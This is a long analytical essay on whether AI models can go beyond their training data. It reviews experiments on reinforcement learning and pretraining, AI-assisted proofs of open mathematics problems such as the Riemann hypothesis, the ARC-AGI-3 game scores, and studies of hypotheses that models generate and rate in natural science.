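In the parity experiments, a small share of demonstrations was enough. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, looked for the point at which the share becomes too small. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated word problems, each a chain of arithmetic operations presented as a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Generating the problems let them control the number of operations and the kind of story in each one. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

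During pretraining, the model saw problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story. In a second kind, it saw only two-operation problems, and few or none of those. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 problems, half from each kind. It failed on the second kind when that kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1% it worked, and the model improved greatly even on 20-operation problems.

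The model had to combine the long chains it knew from the first kind of story with the subject matter of the second, so the result is evidence about new combinations as well as rare items. But the model practised that combination during reinforcement learning. Also, 1% isn't very rare. If the shares refer to tokens, 1% of this pretraining data is about 100 million tokens, and the 0.1% share that failed is still about 10 million. A larger model might need far less, as the study of how models store facts would suggest, but the experiment used only one model size.

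Developers who know in advance what is missing can add it in *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model still predicts text, but on data close to what it will later practise. Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared mid-training alone, reinforcement learning alone and three mixtures of the two, all using the same total computing. On problems well beyond the pretraining range, a mixture beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Like Ng's remedy, mid-training makes rare things more common, and it has the same limit.

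In chess, researchers can check every move exactly and use millions of recorded human games. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on games from the website Lichess. They then showed the models examples of analysis written as sequences of moves, and finally used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move was right. To keep the puzzles new to the models, they removed from the pretraining data every game that passed through a puzzle's starting position.

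Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the models that had become better at predicting human games were also better at puzzles after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after a large amount, so more reinforcement learning did not remove the differences left by pretraining. Models with more pretraining data also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the estimated puzzle score with unlimited reinforcement learning ranged from 12% to 47% across ten runs, depending mostly on how good the pretraining had been.

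Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model that they trained on mathematical text. They warn against applying the numerical results from chess to language models in general, because chess has a vocabulary of 81 tokens and a perfect checker.

Experiments with general-purpose models give some support to the idea that missing knowledge limits reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached a plateau during reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The researchers then gave them 1,000 examples of chess reasoning by OpenAI's o3, but the plateau remained, and one model got worse. They suspected that the models lacked chess knowledge, not reasoning ability. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, had more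 success with a 7-billion-parameter model that first trained on purpose-made chess data and later beat the leading open reasoning models at chess. Here too, several measures taken before reinforcement learning, including how often the model hallucinated, predicted performance afterwards.

### Sharpening or new ability

If pretraining limits what a model can do, reinforcement learning may only make the model more consistent at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started much of the recent debate by arguing this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models at small k, but the base models caught up or overtook them at large k. In terms of the arithmetic above, reinforcement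 learning had raised p on problems where p was already above zero.

The latest evidence for this view comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3-4B, an open model, on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard US school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's single-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens, or some 250 in a typical solution, and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, recovered 35% on its own.

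With 256 tries per problem, this mixed system solved 67.5% and the trained model 61.4%. Reinforcement learning had made the model's solutions less varied, which helps on a single try but hurts when a checker can pick the best of hundreds. So the training that raises p on average may lower it on the hardest problems, which need many tries.

The trained model had learned something about which choice to make at a few hundred positions, even if the base model could write everything in between. Substituting the base model's own first choice at those positions raised accuracy only to 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choice. Making the base model more decisive without training, by favouring outputs to which it already assigned high probability, gave no consistent gain on these problems.

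In the chess study, too, uniform sharpening explained only part of the change. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also raised correct moves with initial probabilities below 5% into the model's top three. Shen and colleagues describe these moves as nearly absent before training, which slightly overstates their rarity. A chess position often has around 30 legal moves, so random guessing would give each about a 3% chance, and a move with a 4% chance would usually turn up within a few dozen tries. Training also strengthened wrong moves on the hard puzzles. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 tries hardly changed and sometimes fell.

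Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) present a stronger case for new ability in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a model on made-up rules for replacing strings of letters, such as dff → b, always applied one at a time. They then asked it to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. The hardest problems were too long to solve within that limit by applying one rule at a time.

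The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries each, so its average chance per try was probably below 1 in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems reliably within 16 tries. It had learned to merge steps. Given the rules ae → c and bc → a, for example, it could go straight from bae to a. The pretraining data contained no merged steps, and the researchers rewarded the model only for ending on the right letter.

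This is consistent with the rule that reinforcement learning cannot start from a zero chance of success, because a model needs a chance above zero only on some of its practice problems. Here, 60% of the problems were short enough to solve without merging steps. The model could earn rewards on those, discover merged steps along the way and then use them on the harder problems. The limit is therefore much less severe than it looks from a single question, provided that someone can supply easier problems that lead towards the hard ones.

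A repeat with Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits, gave the same result, and the merged steps carried over to a pattern that training had never required. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found a similar boundary with their word problems. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised single-try accuracy but not pass@128. On longer problems it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, as long as the practice problems were slightly beyond what the model had seen. They argue that the two sides of the 2025 debate were right about different problems, since mathematics and coding benchmarks contain a lot of material that pretraining already covers.

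These are gains on new combinations, like the earlier one with simulated gravity and moving containers. By contrast, the model failed on problems that combined two mathematical skills, perhaps because none of its attempts happened to contain the link between them.

Sharpening alone would still be very useful. Raising p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 cuts the average number of tries from 1,000 to 2. It also helps when users have no way to check answers, because the checking took place during training. Both benefits depend on the new problem resembling the practice problems. In the earlier mathematics experiments, training on one method sometimes made a model worse at problems that needed another.

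A lax checker also does more lasting damage in training than when picking among answers, because the model learns whatever the checker accepts. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method that discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the successful ones. The simpler method improved faster at first but then stalled. Some successful attempts contained invalid steps that happened to do no harm, and the model copied those too. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it tended to suppress steps that were common in failures. Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained models with a reward that also depended on the intermediate steps, and accuracy on their hardest problems rose by 4% to 5%.

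None of these studies tested a new concept. The merged rules come closest, because the model had never seen them and nobody had named them, but each only abbreviates rules that the model already had. They are interesting mainly because they arose from the 256-token limit in the letter puzzles, which made abbreviations useful. A checker can raise the probability of a new concept only by rewarding solutions that the concept helps to produce, because nobody can write a test for an idea that nobody has had. Nobody has yet shown that a pressure like the token limit could lead a model to something like the number zero, which did more than shorten what people could already write.

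## Evidence from unsolved mathematics and unfamiliar games

In the reinforcement learning experiments, someone always knew the right answer beforehand, whereas an open problem in mathematics has no known published solution. A model that solves one is therefore producing at least a new combination of ideas rather than repeating its training data, unless an obscure paper already contained the answer or the developer had access to unpublished work. In 2026, models helped to solve hundreds of open problems, which they could not have done if they always failed on what they had never seen.

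Some of these problems were famous. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems to count how many well-known ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved each year, none with any stated use of AI. The count for 2026 reached 13 by the end of November, all with AI, though three of those were claimed solutions that Wikipedia had not yet listed.

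### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker confirms every step.

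| Kind of result | Number of problems | Share of the 4,000 posed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any result released | 372 | 9.3 |
| Full solution claimed | about 234 | 5.9 |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9 |

Some of the manuscripts were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours, and Leech and colleagues add that 14 others needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some serious errors and worries most about the results without Lean proofs, which are more than half. In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and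 found them internally consistent. That doesn't establish that each formal statement matches the original problem, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

OpenAI says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか* (2026) cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that nearly all the results came from one instruction to one agent, though some took several tries. If the average leaves out the failed problems, and each of those used as much computing as a solved one, the computing per success was about eleven times higher, or 32 hours. Even that is far less than a one-in-a-million answer would need, since finding one would take millions of tries.

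Only 78 of the model's 372 results are counterexamples, which a program can find by testing many candidates. Most of the others prove or disprove general statements, so the model was mostly not searching for examples.

### Why a list of successes gives no failure rate

Suppose two companies each publish a list of 372 problems their models solved. If one company gave its model 400 problems and the other gave its model 40,000, the success rates were 93% and 0.9%.

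OpenAI did publish a total, so the table above can show percentages. But it has not listed the problems its model failed to solve, so nobody can check the total or see how hard those problems were. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to list them. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, about five times the October figure. The choice of problems can change a rate that much.

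According to Infobae, several mathematicians also doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions, because those questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, some of the "open problems" may have been unsolved only because nobody had posed them before.

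For the dispute about frequency, which problems the model fails on matters more than how many. A sceptic would expect it to fail mostly on problems that need rarely used techniques, or ideas that nobody has had. Someone could test this by sorting all 4,000 problems by how much mathematicians have written about the methods each seems to need, and comparing success rates along the list. The test has to include the failures. If the published proofs mostly use familiar techniques, that may be because the problems that needed something else are among the 3,600 or so failures.

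A better test sets the problems, the number of attempts and the budget in advance, and reports every outcome. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the FrontierMath benchmark, built its FrontierMath Erdős set around a known number of attempts and a fixed budget. If a model solved 9 of 100 problems under such rules, its success rate on problems of that kind would probably be between 4% and 16%. This range is wide, but readers could also examine the 91 problems the model didn't solve.

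A model that always solves the same 9% of problems would get about the same score on a single pass over 4,000 problems as a model with a 9% chance on every problem. Repeated attempts would distinguish them. With a reliable checker and enough tries, the second model would eventually solve nearly all the problems, while the first would stay at 9%. The sceptical argument is much stronger if current models are like the first.

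### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file. People still have to check that this statement expresses the problem they care about, and that any accompanying paper gives the same argument. Both checks became contentious in two cases that OpenAI presented as progress on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

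The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for moving fluids can break down and produce infinities. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked on it for some 88 hours, or nearly 900,000 agent-hours, a much larger search than those behind the October results.

OpenAI also published a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that this proof did not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result probably holds, but anyone who uses the paper to judge how original the ideas are may be judging an argument that was never checked in Lean.

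Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were also working on the problem and alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. A solution that drew on someone's unpublished work would be weaker evidence that a model can handle something new, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the model had access to. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result of their own, in which the breakdown needs no outside force.

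Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the forces between elementary particles. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved that the theory exists. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private for about a month and released it after criticism.

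The committee's published assessments mostly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects to the claims themselves in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026). He denies that the material solves half the prize problem and sees little of the new thinking he believes the subject needs. Woit is a hostile reader who had spent only a short time with a very long document, but a formal check could not answer his objection that the theorem falls short of what the field was asking for.

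### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function called zeta, which takes complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part. It states that, apart from some trivial cases, zeta equals zero only where the real part is 1/2. This would mean that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they can be. Mathematicians had long been able to rule out other zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8.

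On 20 November Alpöge posted a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified it the next day. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that they confirmed the theorem matches Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, which rules out the kind of mismatch that affected the other claims. Sutherland found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

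There is strong evidence that the proof is correct, because several independently written checkers accepted it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of Lean's core is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

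Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but not every extension of the conjecture to wider classes of functions. The Clay Institute still listed the original problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reported on 4 December that the institute had not decided about the prize.

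The Riemann proof is also harder to dismiss as cherry-picking than the October list, because the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about advanced AI, as saying that people could reasonably have wondered whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. The proof still gives no failure rate, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts came before it.

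Claude worked with Alpöge, who began with a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and by his account Claude determined how many the argument needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in them.

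Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a newspaper report in which the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The comparison supports Marcus's point that the proof depended on human guidance, but it doesn't fit the October results well, since most of them needed only one instruction. On the evidence so far, a model can solve some open problems with almost no help and much harder ones with an expert's help.

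Claude may not have been the only route to a proof either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, his former thesis adviser, said the proof takes a completely different approach and has no major gaps, but Masullo says it is not fit for submission.

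### Known techniques or new ideas

In March the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In October he said the problem was still beyond AI and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050, according to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. The proof arrived about five weeks later.

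The October results are easier to assess because people have had longer to read them. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. Leech and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The paper introduces a new sieve, a method for counting numbers by filtering out unwanted ones, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

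By the definitions used here, that is a new combination. Ball (2026), in *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*, reports that James Maynard, also at Oxford, called it the most important result in analytic number theory for 100 years. Ball also notes that some of the other proofs are probably correct but of little value.

The clearest case is a smaller theorem in the same release. OpenAI's model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of L-functions whose real part would lie very close to 1, do not exist. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians were posting simpler and simpler versions of the proof within a month. Ben Green of Oxford found an especially elegant one through conversations with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and said he claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, cut the proof to three pages by looking for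 more elementary, classical tools.

Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had tried for decades to prove this theorem. If three pages of mostly classical mathematics are enough to prove it, they probably lacked the right way to combine known tools. This is roughly what we would expect from the earlier count of possible combinations, since specialists can try very few of them. However, Barreto worked backwards from a known proof. A short argument can contain a new idea, and people often find simple versions of an idea only after someone has had it.

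Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether any procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the whole-number version in 1970, but the version for fractions remained open because nobody could define the whole numbers among the fractions with a suitable kind of formula. Leech and colleagues report that the model's 62-page proof does not need such a definition. Avoiding the step that had blocked everyone looks more original than joining two methods. But the proof depends on two other results in the October release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

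No one can yet say much about the ideas in the Riemann proof. Alpöge chose not to release Claude's explanation in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Keating's first impression was that the proof uses completely different ingredients from the quasi-Riemann proof. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was.

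The proof should soon be easier to read. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team had compressed its 17 million lines to about 76,000 by 29 November. Since more than 99% of the text could be removed, the original length is weak evidence of how deep the argument is.

Zador is sceptical. He writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching deeper than any human could. He adds that he is not a mathematician and that a program generated his map of the proof. Pagel argues that nobody can solve such problems by brute force. She says the systems work more like a research team, proposing strategies, breaking a problem into smaller claims and abandoning dead ends. The two accounts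 may be similar, since Deep Blue also had to judge which positions were promising. They differ on how much of the success came from the quality of the guesses rather than their number.

Mathematicians distinguish proving statements from "theory building", which means creating the concepts that explain why statements are true. Hindustan Times gives the example of a calculator that could not subtract three from two before someone had developed negative numbers, much like the case of zero in the small-model experiments. David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, doubts that AI can build theories. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, he discusses compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets hospital scanners build an image from far fewer scans. He thinks current models could have sped up its invention with people involved, but would not have identified which questions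 to ask. If OpenAI's model did pose some of its own October problems, that is weak evidence against his view, since a narrow technical question falls far short of the idea behind a new kind of scanner.

In Forshaw's article, Eugenia Cheng goes further and objects that what the AI companies are doing is not mathematics. Her objection is about the purpose of mathematics. A proof can be new even if nobody understands it, and forecasts depend on whether models can produce new things that work.

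If mathematicians eventually find a new concept in the Riemann proof, then a model helped to form one, and Howard's claim that models cannot do so would be seriously undermined. If they find only known techniques, then the problem that experts most expected to need a new concept did not need one, and new concepts matter less for mathematical progress than almost anyone believed. Either finding would weaken the sceptical argument. The sceptic's best remaining reply is that the decisive idea was Alpöge's. The obvious candidate is his substitute for Stepanov's calculus, and readers of the shortened proof should be able to tell how much the proof depends on it.

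### The ARC-AGI-3 games

Mathematics is among the most thoroughly documented subjects, so a model working on an open problem can draw on a vast literature. François Chollet, who argues in his textbook that success depends entirely on familiarity, created the ARC tests to remove that advantage. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the aim as testing whether agents can adapt on the fly to novel interactive environments.

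When ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report from 3 September, gives Astra's score as 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. The games came from a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send through the companies' servers when it tests their models. No higher score under the same conditions seems to have appeared by early December.

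Those conditions include a standard harness, the software that shows a model the state of a game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own features. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes Astra's score to the harness and reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

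OpenAI had shown in July how much the harness matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it kept its reasoning from one move to the next and the system condensed the record of play when it grew too long. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

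Constantin is right that 99.9% should not be compared with other companies' scores, because those companies cannot use OpenAI's harness. But "not the model" goes too far, because better memory only helps a player who can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and would otherwise forget them. Sol's improvement suggests that some early failures on ARC-AGI-3, which looked like an inability to handle anything new, were partly failures of memory.

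OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may look back on Astra as the model that brought AGI. ARC Prize disagrees, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, because even a perfect score on the games would not prove AGI. The games are closed and deterministic (the same move in the same situation always has the same effect). But ARC Prize found that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and needed on average about half as many actions per level as people.

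### Whether practice explains the scores

Anyone can play the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for reinforcement learning. Astra's score came a little over five months after the test's release. OpenAI has not published what Astra trained on, so outsiders do not know whether it practised on such games. Sotala, who argued from failures on sliding puzzles, would presumably not count success after that much opportunity to practise as evidence.

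That seems too strong. The test games still differ from the public ones, so a model that had practised would have to combine familiar kinds of rule in unfamiliar ways. In the bouncing-ball experiment, a small model combined complications it had only practised separately, which suggests that reinforcement learning can teach this. But the 62.7% score would be evidence that Astra can adapt to unfamiliar situations in general only if it had not practised. If it had, the score would show that it can adapt to unfamiliar members of a family it knows well, which is what Ng's remedy of building practice environments should produce.

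Practice probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Sol's score tripled without any further training. The comparison with people has the same problem, since most of the human players had presumably grown up with puzzle games and were also playing new games of a familiar kind.

The first scores, which were below 1%, are the only ones that practice certainly did not affect, because those models were trained before anyone had seen the test. These scores probably understate what the models could do, given what OpenAI later found about memory. A fair measurement would need a new kind of game, a harness that lets every model keep its notes and reasoning, and tests on the day of release, before any developer could train on the games. Repeating it with a second kind of game, as different as possible from the first, would show whether a high score depends on the kind of game or carries over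 to games that nobody had prepared for.

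## Evidence from natural science, where ideas are costly to check

A computer can check a proof in hours, but checking a hypothesis about a drug or an enzyme requires an experiment. Evaluating candidates, one of Sutton's three steps, is therefore much more expensive in natural science than in mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast, and that checking is more complex and costly in the life sciences.

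Experiments are also less reliable than proof assistants. Scientists commonly count a result as positive if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If one in 100 of a model's hypotheses is true and experiments detect every true one, only about one in six positive results would be right. Repeating the positive experiments independently would raise that share to about 80%, but would require 106 experiments in total for each true hypothesis.

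A correct prediction can rest on a wrong idea. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths across London in the mid-nineteenth century. He thought the disease came from noxious vapours that collected in low-lying places, and he did find more deaths there. But those districts were also closer to the contaminated Thames. Farr had organised his records around air, so he could not find the true cause in them. He was asking the wrong question, whereas an open problem in mathematics comes with its question already stated.

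### How scientists rated machine-made ideas

No laboratory can test thousands of ideas from dozens of models, so researchers usually ask experts to rate them. The largest study of this kind is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), for which Bao, Wu and colleagues collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An OpenAI reasoning model extracted the puzzle and background from each paper, and a filter removed anything that revealed the paper's own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

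Each paper's authors received the five most distinct proposals. They rated each one on how novel and feasible it was, how likely it was to be true and how willing they were to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The models had a good deal of help because the study gave them puzzles from finished papers, which were already well-posed questions. The study therefore tested how well models answer scientific questions, but not whether they can find them.

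Models without reasoning training produced closely similar ideas, a pattern Bao and colleagues call a "hivemind". Reasoning models' ideas differed more from each other and from the authors' ideas, and model size alone did not explain the difference. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether reasoning models' ideas were more or less varied than people's.

Authors rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which states that there is no effect or no difference, for example that a drug does nothing for a disease. Every model proposed one even less often, including two research agents that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that journals publish few null results, so the training text contains few, and that models weaken rare forms of reasoning when they compress that text. If so, this frequency effect applies to a type of claim rather than a topic.

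The finding concerns what models propose unprompted. Any of these models could presumably write that drug A does not affect disease B if asked. Training models to give helpful answers may also discourage them from proposing that there is no effect, and the study doesn't separate this influence from that of pretraining.

### Automated judges

If language models could tell good ideas from bad ones, scientists would need far fewer experiments. Bao and colleagues gave three 2025 models the same instructions and scale as the scientists who served as human raters. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle of the scale.

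The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings. The table shows how often each judge, given two ideas, picked the same one as the scientist. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Novelty (%) | Feasibility (%) | Probability of being true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64 | 62 | 67 |
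| Best existing model of human preferences | 49 | 53 | 55 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43 | 41 | 55 |

Two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, but that was a different task, so the comparison is rough. Still, the results suggest that scientists' taste is partly learnable and that models without this training had not learned it.

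Automated judges may also favour the wrong ideas. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), language models rated research questions written by models as highly novel and preferred them to the questions behind real papers. Human experts preferred the real questions far more often than the models did. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) notes that automated judges tend to favour conventional ideas and discard new ones. Judging could therefore introduce a frequency effect. A judge might discard an unusual but correct hypothesis before anyone tested it, and reinforcement learning with such a judge would teach the model that proposed it to stop proposing such ideas.

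### What ratings can show about truth

A scientist who rates an idea's probability of being true is making a prediction. Bao and colleagues did not test any of the ideas, so their study cannot show how many were right.

Scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as more probable and feasible but less novel. Bao and colleagues treat this as a bias, but the ratings can't distinguish bias from knowledge the scientists had gained by doing the research in their papers. If their evidence supported their own hypothesis, they had good reason to think a similar one was probably true.

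Ratings are least useful for ideas that would overturn a field, because experts in that field see such ideas as improbable. Probability mattered most to the scientists in the study. A one-point rise in an idea's rated probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to adopt it, compared with 0.12 points for novelty. A model that proposed something as strange as Einstein's early ideas about gravity would probably have scored badly.

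Scientists' ratings of ideas can also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the same scientists rated one human-written idea in two separate waves to control for shifts in their standards. Results also depend on the question and the field. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), language-processing researchers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, with no significant difference in feasibility. In the 2026 study, social scientists rated AI ideas as less novel, less feasible and less probable than scientists in any other field did.

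Bao and colleagues also looked for effects on science as a whole in about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of papers whose abstracts reported no null result had been falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then rose sharply in both fields. This fits the finding that models rarely propose null hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the models caused the rise. When scientists use a chatbot to shorten an abstract, it may drop the sentence about the null result even though the research is the same.

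### Zahavy on inventing axioms

Some critics think natural science needs something language models lack entirely. If that is right, their arguments should still hold for a model that handled rare and common items equally well.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter. Scientists move from experience to axioms by an intuitive jump, and then deduce consequences that they can test. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, matches this to three kinds of reasoning:

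- deduction, which applies a rule to a case
- induction, which finds a rule in many cases
- abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising

He argues that language models are good at induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction, but cannot come up with new axioms, which takes abduction.

Zahavy's case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory had almost no known errors. The one anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. According to Zahavy, a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had nothing driving it to replace Newton's concepts of space and time, and might also have added Vulcan. Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof and a physicist in an accelerating lift, and concluded that gravity and acceleration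 are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy thinks that inventing such axioms requires simulated physical experience, which future AI systems might get from "world models", simulations in which they can act.

Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory. He also accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*.

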